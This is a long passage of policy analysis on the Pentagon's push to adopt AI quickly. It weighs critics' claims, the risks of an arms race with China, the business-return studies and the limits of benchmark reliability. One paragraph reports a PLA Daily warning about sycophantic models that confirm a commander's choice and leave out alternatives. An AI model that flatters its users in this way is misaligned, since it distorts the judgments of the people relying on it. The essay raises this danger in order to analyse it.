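The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* gives the most favorable of the early readings, calling the strategy a "meaningful policy shift" rather than another vision document. It argues that the department has usually failed at adopting technology, not at inventing it. The strategy addresses this weakness by making other offices copy the pace-setting projects and by removing obstacles to doing so. On this view, the fast-follow rule is the most important part, although it looks easy to satisfy on paper, because it turns a few pilot projects into a change across the department.

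The institute found the design serious but did not assume that it would work. It warned that wider data sharing gives spies and hackers more to attack, and that the 30-day rule for new models could leave the department dependent on a few vendors. It thought enforcement was the hardest problem and left open whether anyone would carry out the design. It expected "pockets of excellence rather than department-wide advantage" unless offices really shared data, accepted each other's security approvals and shipped the copied projects.

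Abou-Elias and Hartung think the Pentagon will carry out the strategy, which worries them because they consider the deployment reckless. They point to the electronic battlefield in Vietnam as an earlier "miracle" that failed. General William Westmoreland thought the new sensors might be as revolutionary as the tank or the helicopter, but the Viet Cong responded with fairly simple countermeasures.

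The critics' strongest complaint is that the department measures success by the rate of adoption and "not by reliability or performance". This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asked for a measure of "mission impact", though he didn't define it. The critics also became more confident without new evidence. In their first article, they wrote that the haste "raises serious questions" about performance. *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"* (2026), published after the Iran war began, says it "will almost certainly lead to flawed weapons systems", but includes no new data on how any AI system performed. The historical cases are a good reason to be suspicious of the promises, but they can't show that flawed weapons are almost certain.

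Defense One focused more on what the strategy repeated and left out than on whether it was serious. It counted this as the Pentagon's third AI acceleration strategy in four years, and the order on sharing data also repeats an old one. This repetition is a bad sign because a promise binds a leader only if breaking it has consequences, and nobody seems to have faced serious ones for the earlier delays. But the new strategy is more detailed, which makes a broken promise easier to spot.

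Defense One also stressed that the strategy leaves out the department's AI ethics principles, which are meant to help commanders with questions such as how much human control a weapon needs. If anything, the omission suggests that the strategy is more than show. Hegseth's insistence on "any lawful use" brought a damaging fight with Anthropic, whose model his forces were using, and someone who only wanted publicity would probably have avoided it. The fight is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that the systems are reliable.

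### Five tests

Signaling theory and these readings suggest five things to look for.

| Test | What would count | What a weak department could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Actual payments for AI, especially where another program loses funds | Announce a large contract |
| Binding rules | Requirements that the department can't waive for itself | Issue a memorandum and grant exceptions |
| Deadlines met | Working products in regular use by the promised date | Stage a demonstration or hand in a list |
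| Measured performance | Error rates in realistic conditions, compared with the old method | Report users, prompts and hours saved |
| Failures disclosed | Public accounts of errors and of systems withdrawn because of them | Publish only successes |

Spending is the easiest evidence both to check and to overrate. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite a ten-year, $5.6 billion Army contract with the software company Salesforce. The headline value of such contracts is often a ceiling, so later payments are better evidence than the announcement. Even those payments show only that the department wants AI, because it would have to pay much the same for software that didn't work.

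Rules bind the department only if somebody else can enforce them. Hegseth or a successor can withdraw a memorandum, but only Congress can change a law. A rule that forces offices to adopt AI is evidence of commitment, while a rule that keeps a system out of service until it passes a test is evidence of confidence in that system. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggested a compromise for the Barrier Removal Board, in which every waiver would come with continuous evaluation and auditable records.

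The department's deadlines are public, and it has already missed the one in July. Meeting a deadline wouldn't prove that a change is real, though, because engineers can rehearse a demonstration until it works once. The institute proposed tracking how long a capability takes to reach its first operational use, how often other offices reuse it, and its "rollback time", which is how quickly the department can return to an earlier version after an update goes wrong. Rollback time is a particularly good measure because the department can't report it without disclosing that some updates failed.

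The 1991 Gulf War is a useful precedent for measuring performance. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite an audit by the General Accounting Office, Congress's watchdog, which checked a claim by the Pentagon and its contractors that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. The auditors found that each successfully destroyed target had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. The claim would have scored well on tests of money and use, because the weapons were real and American forces had used them in a war they won. Outsiders with access to the records were needed to show how inaccurate it was.

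Disclosed failures come closest to testing the charge of peacocking, because that charge is partly about concealment. A department with few serious failures loses far less by describing them than a department with many, which is the kind of difference Spence's model requires. Officials could still mislead people by disclosing only trivial errors, so a useful disclosure includes how often a system was used and how often it was wrong. A department that disclosed no failures would be the hardest to judge, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was excellent systems, bad record-keeping or ordinary secrecy.

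## Does an arms race justify putting speed first?

Even if the Pentagon published its error rates, it would have to decide how many errors to accept to get a system sooner. Hegseth argues that it should tolerate more risk because other countries are moving fast. He told his audience at SpaceX that the department had been running a "peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race". He didn't name a rival in AI, though China is the obvious candidate, and he gave no evidence of how fast any rival is moving.

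### The best case for speed

The strongest version of the argument is that a military learns faster by using new tools early. One that gives operators a tool in March and fixes it in April and again in May will probably know more by December than one that spent the year deliberating. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth wrote of gathering feedback "within days not years" and updating software faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, early use tests a tool in one respect better than a laboratory can, because a real enemy reacts.

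Delay can also leave troops with a less reliable system. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that a security authorization takes at least a year, and by then the carefully checked model may be obsolete. If the newest model makes half as many mistakes as the older one, troops must use the worse model until the new one is approved.

Waiting can also do harm. Sailors could die because software that would have spotted a missile was still in testing and not yet on their ship, and no investigator would think to blame the delay.

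The United States may also face a deadline. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Department of War's annual report to Congress, says that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A tool that arrived in 2028 would be too late for a war fought in 2027, however well it had been tested. But the date is a target for readiness, and according to the report, China's leaders were still unsure whether their forces could take the island against American opposition.

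Hegseth concluded from this that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He did not say whether he meant how software behaves or agreement among offices. Elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligns" to describe guidance that fits his policy. Annett, writing for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, used the word in another sense when she observed that the emphasis on fast decisions tends to play down "alignment with multinational norms".

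Hegseth's trade-off is easy to defend if he meant offices or paperwork, because moving faster would then only duplicate some work and annoy a few officials. But he also wanted testing to be less of an obstacle, so he was accepting some technical risk either way.

### When is a delay worth it?

Hegseth was comparing two risks, and a little arithmetic makes the comparison explicit. Holding a system back for more testing is worthwhile if:

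(fall in the risk of failure × cost of a failure) > (rise in the risk of losing the lead × cost of losing it)

Suppose three more months of testing would cut a targeting tool's chance of causing a serious failure from 10% to 4%. Suppose also that such a failure would do 100 units of harm, counting lives, money and reputation, and that losing the military lead to China would do 1,000. Whether the testing is worth the delay then depends on how much the delay endangers the lead. The table shows the results for this case and three others.

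| Case | Fall in failure risk | Cost of a failure | Gain from waiting | Rise in risk of losing the lead | Cost of losing the lead | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting tool, comfortable lead | 6 points | 100 | 6 | 0.5 points | 1,000 | 5 | Wait |
| Targeting tool, close race | 6 points | 100 | 6 | 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | Field it now |
| Office chatbot, comfortable lead | 6 points | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 points | 1,000 | 0.1 | Field it now |
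| Tool that could start a war by mistake, close race | 6 points | 1,000 | 60 | 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | Wait |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Hegseth was wrong to apply his rule to everything. The rule is probably right for a chatbot that drafts letters. It could be right or wrong for a targeting tool, and a close race alone doesn't make it right if a failure would be bad enough.

The harm from waiting is also easy to exaggerate. Losing the lead would be a disaster for the Pentagon, but one tool arriving three months late is very unlikely to cause that. Hegseth could fairly answer that delays add up, and that the whole force falls behind if every office takes three months over every update. But failures add up too, so a policy of hurrying everything needs the same calculation as a decision to hurry one tool.

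If an AI tool fails badly, commanders might stop trusting it or Congress might restrict it, which can slow adoption more than testing would have. But holding a tool back also means its makers miss what they would have learned from its users.

The department has published none of the figures needed for the comparison: how often its AI systems fail, how much further testing would help, how it values the harm from a mistaken strike, and how far a few months' delay would change the balance with China. It may have good reasons to keep some of these secret, and perhaps nobody knows how much a delay would matter. But Hegseth didn't ask for these figures either. The metrics he ordered mostly cover the gains from moving fast, and he would also need failure rates to find out whether he was right to put speed first.

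### What is China's military doing with AI?

The best public evidence of what China's military wants is its requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Much of what the PLA asked for resembles what the Pentagon wants. The requests included decision support systems for targeting, better ways to detect American ships and submarines, and software that predicts political unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

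The PLA often gave contractors only three to six months. Hegseth gave his pace-setting projects six months to hold their first demonstrations, and the PLA was setting similar deadlines at least a year before he did. This is the best evidence for his claim about rivals.

However, these are requests, and Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether they led to anything that worked. Most of the budgets were fairly small. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and many were probably trial purchases from which the PLA expected little. Running many cheap experiments that are likely to fail is not so different from a science fair. The PLA has red tape too, since many of the requests excluded companies less than three years old. The study covers only unclassified documents, though, so it could have missed the most serious projects.

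The PLA does go on to make purchases. CSET, where Probasco and her co-authors work, had earlier collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. But like American contracts, these awards don't show that the products worked.

Less than three weeks before Hegseth signed his memorandum, the Department of War released its China report, which discussed the AI-enabled aircraft and drones on show at China's 2024 Zhuhai air show. Pentagon officials judged the advertised AI features to be either "aspirational future-oriented claims" or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". Several unmanned systems that China promoted as using AI to navigate and coordinate generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them a lot of other input.

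This closely resembles what Assaad calls AI peacocking, and the department had noticed it in the country whose progress is supposed to justify American haste.

The officials did find reasons to worry. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), they told Congress that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024. They thought a shortage of advanced chips was still holding back China's AI industry, but they described how its companies got around this. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Most of the Pentagon report's evidence is from 2024, which is old for a subject that changes this fast.

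The newer evidence shows more ambition but reveals little about performance. *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Sizov, 2026), an article in Ukrainian, reported that Xi Jinping called in July for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who directs the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in a leading Chinese defense journal that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time.

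Other Chinese military writers are much more cautious. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a June article in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. According to the article, a sycophantic model, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear, could confirm a choice the commander had already made, distort the assessment behind it and leave out the alternatives, making miscalculation and collateral damage more likely. American critics describe much the same danger when they write about automation bias and confirmation bias.

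Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for this kind of caution. The number of articles with the claim that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Overall AI coverage grew 2.6-fold over the same period, which accounts for much of the increase. Lim also stressed that an official newspaper shows the institution's approved position but can't show what officers privately believe.

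Bresnick, who co-wrote the wish-list study, had earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). In them, Chinese defense experts worried about poor data, weak testing and networks that might not survive a war. So the PLA, much like the Pentagon, is probably rushing to adopt AI while worrying about its technical problems.

### Is the United States ahead or behind?

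Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that the United States must build on its "lead over our adversaries", and in the speech he promised to "extend our lead". That fits poorly with the image of Americans at a science fair while their rivals prepare for war. Both can be true only if the United States is ahead but losing ground, which Emil Michael seems to believe. *China May Overtake the US in the AI Technology Race, Pentagon Says* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reports that he said in August that China could overtake the United States and endanger its economic and military superiority.

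It is reasonable to fear losing a lead, but how much haste that justifies depends on the size of the lead and how fast it is shrinking, and Hegseth gave no estimate of either. Three months of extra testing would cut a one-year US lead to nine months, provided the same delay doesn't recur with every update, but would put the United States behind if its lead were only two months.

The answer also depends on what one measures. The Pentagon's China report and Probasco and colleagues both acknowledge that American companies have the best models. American forces have also used AI in a real war, against Iran, whereas China has not fought a major war since 1979. Nobody outside the two militaries knows which has more units using AI routinely and well. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best models does not guarantee that the United States will deploy them better, and the Foreign Policy Research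 Institute also sees the race as an "adoption contest".

Hegseth is therefore right to worry about adoption. But adoption requires tools that people trust enough to keep using, and testing is one of the main ways to earn that trust.

Americans have misjudged an arms race before. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States had more long-range missiles. Assaad's word "fabricated" is too strong for today's fear, because China's thousands of requests and contracts are real. But the public evidence doesn't justify the word "wartime" either, since it consists mostly of small experiments and officials' calls to action.

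### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyzes how competition can make rivals careless. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

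Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level of *s*. If the other team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − *d*. It prefers to win this way whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the other team a reason to overtake it.

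With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, meaning each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the lead grows to 0.5 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety.

In this model, a bigger lead is a reason to be more careful. If Hegseth is right that the United States is well ahead, it has room for more testing than a country that is level with its rival, which weakens his argument for haste.

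The model fits the Pentagon imperfectly. It assumes a race with a single finish line and a disaster that hurts everyone equally, but militaries adopt AI over many years and can withdraw a bad tool. A faulty American targeting system would mainly harm American forces and the civilians near its targets, and China might even benefit. A military therefore has a selfish reason to test its weapons, which the model omits.

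*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) raises concerns about the language of racing as well as the race itself. It argues that such talk can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners, and that it could start a race where none existed. The Pentagon has sent Beijing two very different messages. In the preface to the China report, it described relations between the two countries as "stronger than they have been in many years" and promised to "make clear our peaceful intentions". Less than three weeks later, Hegseth spoke of a wartime arms race.

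The PLA requests of 2023 and 2024 came before his speech, so it can't have caused them. Earlier American announcements might have contributed to them, but the procurement documents can't show whether they did.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) objected to the term "arms race", which scholars usually reserve for rivals that increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. AI spending was nowhere near that level, since one estimate he cited put it at roughly 0.7% of the American defense budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the missile. But he still saw a danger that competition could lead militaries to shorten their testing.

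Total defense spending now looks a little more like a race, mostly because of the United States. In the speech, Hegseth welcomed Trump's proposal for a $1.5 trillion defense budget in fiscal year 2027, about 50% more than the year before. China's announced defense budget grew by 5.2% after inflation in 2024, the same as the year before, and Pentagon officials estimated its true spending at $304 billion to $377 billion. The American figure was only a proposal, most of it has nothing to do with AI, and a dollar buys more in China. Even so, "wartime" describes the proposed American increase better than the Chinese one.

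### Would American caution slow China down?

Defenders of speed can reasonably reply to the race models that American restraint may not change what China does. The evidence from China partly supports them. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in decision support because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgment. Lim similarly argues that Xi hopes machines will compensate for commanders he doesn't trust. Xi has removed five of the six members he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, the PLA's top command body. If they are right, the PLA has its own reasons to hurry, which would remain even if the Pentagon doubled its testing.

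This is a strong argument against unilaterally stopping work on military AI, but a much weaker one against testing. The Pentagon would test a targeting tool to make it hit fewer wrong targets, and that benefit is the same whatever China does. China's response affects only the risk of losing the lead, which has to be weighed against that benefit. In the table's first row, waiting is the better choice even if China continues at full speed.

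Faster American AI development may also help China. Hegseth acknowledged that rivals can "distill" American AI models, which means training their own models on the American ones' output. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic for defense work. If the PLA can learn from each new American model, some of the benefit of building models faster goes to China. This matters less for the Pentagon's own adoption of AI, because rivals can't use distillation to copy the skills of its staff.

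### The talks in Shenzhen

An agreement could slow both countries at once, which unilateral caution can't do. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

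Bessent's longest statement is in Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different rules. A drone swarm that hunts down a single radar truck on its own would break the first rule, but the attack might be too minor to break the second.

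No published official text settles which rule applies. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. Chinese officials did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

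Neither government gave up much, since PLA Daily has been insisting on human command for years and the Pentagon already says that commanders make every decision in Agent Network. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a strike looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the target for an hour or clicked "approve" after two seconds.

Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the competition over AI, and Washington had tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The agreement he described therefore leaves the pressure to hurry unchanged. Nine months earlier, Probasco and colleagues wrote that binding commitments were unlikely but talks might produce minimum technical standards for decision support systems. A shared limit on how often a targeting tool may be wrong would give both militaries a reason to test for longer,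 but Bessent did not mention one.

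## Does evidence from business show that AI falls short of its claims?

Hurrying to adopt AI makes sense only if it is good enough to be worth using. Assaad's main evidence that it isn't comes from business, where a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The study is weak, and most people who quote the 95% figure misunderstand it. Better surveys also find small returns so far, but they are better evidence of how companies use AI than of how often it is wrong.

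### Where the 95% comes from

The study is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025), a report from Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025, the authors interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They wrote in their summary that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on $30–40 billion of investment. Only one set of figures in the report could be the basis for this claim.

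| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The last column divides the share of organizations that succeeded with a tool by the share that piloted one. The 5% covers only tools built for a specific job, such as reviewing contracts, and it appears to be a share of all the organizations, 80% of which never piloted such a tool. Rob Wiblin, who criticized the study in 2026 for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, likened the headline to counting people who have never been on a date as having failed marriages. Of the organizations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. Challapally and colleagues calculated the success rate for chatbots the same way, reporting about 83% (the chart gives 80%), but for custom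 tools they reported a "95% failure rate".

They also set a high bar for success. A note to the chart counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on its "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead defined success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results. They said they had measured returns six months after the pilot, which they conceded may be too short to judge complex systems. A tool that broke even, or would pay for itself in a year, could easily be counted as a failure. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school pointed out that "unsuccessful" here doesn't mean "zero returns", in a post quoted by Raynovich (2025) in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*.

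The sample is also tiny. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organizations. If it was three, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. That range assumes a random sample, but these were organizations willing to talk. His corrected figure of 25% is no more reliable, because it would rest on about ten organizations that ran a pilot. He also overstated the result when he concluded that a quarter of custom tools "rapidly turn a profit", because the authors also counted productivity gains and relied mostly on what people told them.

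Raynovich and Wiblin object that the authors had something to sell. The report blames failure on tools that don't learn and recommends AI agents that do, naming NANDA among the systems that will make this possible. It also advises companies to buy tools from outside partners, which reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools built in-house. Both rates are higher than the 25% in the table, so the report almost certainly uses more than one definition of success. These objections don't prove that most pilots succeeded. Neither does Raynovich's database of more than 130 case studies, which he admits he compiled by looking for successes.

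### What better studies found

Small surveys that ask different questions can produce very different answers. In *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, Romero (2025) contrasts the MIT report with a Wharton report that came out about ten weeks after the MIT report went viral and found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Any return above zero is positive, so that standard is much easier to meet than the MIT report's "marked and sustained" impact.

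Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues published a far better survey, *Firm Data on AI*, in early 2026. They questioned almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used stratified samples, drawn separately from different groups of firms, so that the results would represent firms in general and not just AI enthusiasts. About 70% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

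The nine-in-ten figure supports the 95% less than it seems to, because the same executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If someone with a 40-hour week works twice as fast during those 1.5 hours, they save another 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of the week. Most firms would struggle to notice that. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a real but small gain.

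Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a survey of 734 executives. Most companies had adopted AI widely but shallowly, often just by buying subscriptions. The researchers describe a "productivity paradox" like those that followed earlier technologies, in which gains are slow to appear in the figures. They think this is probably because the extra revenue arrives late.

Company accounts are a useful check on executives' impressions, and so far they are no more encouraging. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. This may be because struggling companies are keener to try AI. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 American financial institutions, estimated that adopting generative AI cut a bank's return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' money)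 by 4.28 percentage points on average. The study describes this as the normal early cost of a major new technology. That could be right, but profits would also fall at first if AI were a bad purchase, and only later data can distinguish the two explanations.

Some evidence still supported the pessimists in the autumn of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. Profit margins and revenue per worker were rising at the seven biggest technology companies but flat across the other 493 in the S&P 500 index. But Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to pay off eventually.

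So Assaad was right that the returns have disappointed, even though she chose a bad study to show it. But these studies can't show that the software is unreliable, because a company will also get a poor return if it gives an excellent tool to the wrong department. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studied companies' use of ChatGPT, concluded that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work.

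### The dotcom comparison

Assaad's comparison with the dotcom bubble has the same weakness. A bubble shows that people paid too much for a technology, not that the technology doesn't work. In the late 1990s investors paid far too much for internet companies, and many of those companies went bankrupt when the market crashed. But the internet worked, and it changed business roughly as enthusiasts had promised, though it took longer and other companies often made the profits.

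*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI's usefulness from its profitability. It cites a study in which customer support staff became more productive with an AI assistant, with the largest gains among the less experienced, and argues that such results weaken the claim that AI has no real uses. But it warns that faster work on particular tasks doesn't automatically lead to profit, and that shareholders may not benefit.

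A crash could still hurt the Pentagon, which might lose updates and technical support for a model its staff had come to depend on if the supplier ran out of money. This risk is a good reason to avoid relying on one company, but it has little to do with whether a model can recognize a school.

### From offices to armies

The MIT report's account of how AI tools disappoint people supports Assaad's argument better than its headline number does. The report blames a "learning gap". Users complained that custom tools didn't learn from feedback, needed too much background information each time, didn't fit the way people worked and broke in unusual cases. One corporate lawyer's firm spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she preferred ChatGPT for drafting. She didn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it repeated the same mistakes.

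Most of these complaints also apply to a military. An analyst might correct a tool that has mistaken a water truck for a missile launcher, then see it make the same mistake the next day. A headquarters with its own procedures for approving strikes will have trouble with software designed around someone else's procedures. Unusual cases matter even more in war than in an office, because an enemy will try to create them.

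The tools' inability to remember corrections is a more complicated problem, because a tool that learns from every correction keeps changing after testers have approved it, and it could learn from a wrong correction as easily as from a right one. A company may accept that in an invoice system, but a military might reasonably prefer a targeting tool that stays the same until someone has tested the next version, even if it doesn't adapt to its users' corrections in the meantime.

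Results also depended on the kind of work. Challapally and colleagues found that tools did well at summarizing calls, handling documents and writing repetitive code, while those that struggled often involved complicated internal logic or "opaque decision support". The successful tasks resemble what people do on GenAI.mil, and the troubled ones are closer to Agent Network. Among users in the study, 70% preferred AI for quick tasks such as emails and summaries, but 90% preferred a human for complex projects. This is only a hint, since the sample was small and the tools of early 2025 are now old, but it is another reason to judge the Pentagon's projects separately.

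Other causes of failure in business apply less to the military. In the MIT survey, the most common barrier was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools, ahead of concerns about the quality of the output. A commander can order subordinates to use a system that a company would have to persuade its employees to adopt. But ordering people to use it also removes a safeguard, since people sometimes refuse to use a tool because it doesn't work.

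The biggest gap in Assaad's use of the study is that the failures behind the 95% were mostly tools that organizations never tried, or tried and didn't put into regular use. Her prediction about civilian deaths requires a military to put bad tools into regular use. A company that drops a disappointing pilot has done what she would want the Pentagon to do. If only 5% of proposed targeting systems reached the field because the rest had failed a fair test, that figure should reassure her. The danger is that the Pentagon will be worse than companies at rejecting bad tools, and the study contains no evidence about that.

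A military sells nothing, so it isn't obvious what a "return" on AI would mean for one. Office work is the easy case, since hours saved on letters are worth roughly the same in any large organization. But a tool that helps a ship's crew spot incoming missiles could have no measurable return for ten years and then save two hundred lives in a minute. Its value is more like that of insurance, and measuring returns over a six-month window would miss it.

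An ordinary productivity figure could be badly misleading for targeting. Suppose analysts without AI approve 50 targets a day and get 4% of them wrong, or two a day. With a new tool, they approve 200 a day and get 3% wrong. Output has quadrupled and the error rate has fallen, but they now make six mistakes a day. Whether that is an improvement depends on the military value of the extra strikes and the harm done by the extra mistakes. Much of that harm falls on people whose losses don't appear in any military budget, whereas a company that makes a bad product tends to lose customers.

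### How much can the models of late 2026 do?

The studies of business returns are also dated, because AI has improved faster than anyone can survey it. The pilots in the MIT report ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization.

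A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that a person finishes in 27 hours, because the tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly software tasks with answers that computers can check. That also makes it easier to train models to do them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarized METR's results on work that needs more judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

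The general claim that AI's capabilities fall short is now out of date. A current model can write software that would take a skilled programmer several days, which few executives were promising their staff in early 2025. But most military decisions are more like judgment tasks than coding tasks, because nobody can automatically check whether a commander chose the best target.

### Right once or right every time

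Assaad's argument requires evidence about reliability, and a model's best performance reveals little about that. METR's horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. In February 2026, METR estimated this horizon at 14 hours and 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, but the estimate fell to 1 hour and 3 minutes for 80% success. METR calculates these figures by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Extending the curve through those two points to 99% success would give a horizon of about nine seconds.

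The nine-second figure is unreliable because the curve is a poor guide so far from the data. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects reliability at that level to improve at a similar pace. But the most widely quoted measure of AI progress still has no figure for the reliability that a targeting system would presumably need.

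Performance also drops when the work gets messier. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked their work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. Those extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticizing other people's extrapolations, so this doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, but it fits Khlaaf and Assaad's distinction between test scores and performance in use.

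In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured consistency directly in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They tested 18 models on 544 questions they had written that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations of a question. Faisal (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this measure.

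On a looser measure, which required only one success in four tries, the same five models scored 100%. They could answer correctly but didn't do so every time. Part of the decline is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and twenty in a row only 54% of the time. An agent carrying out a long task risks an error at every step, and these risks add up unless the agent or someone else catches the mistakes.

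The exam makes models look worse than they would on a random set of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% is not an estimate of how often AI fails at everyday work. The models also had to answer without tools. The pattern of mistakes is still relevant to the Pentagon, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam didn't test Maven's object detectors, which are separate, specialized software, but a language model that reads drone images for a commander could well have the same weakness.

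An occasional error matters less when someone is likely to catch it. An officer who receives a list of five targets can't spot a mistake as easily as someone reading over a letter. The software may have miscounted the vehicles in one of the pictures, and automation bias makes the officer less likely to check. The mugs in Google's pictures also weren't disguised, whereas soldiers have long camouflaged their equipment.

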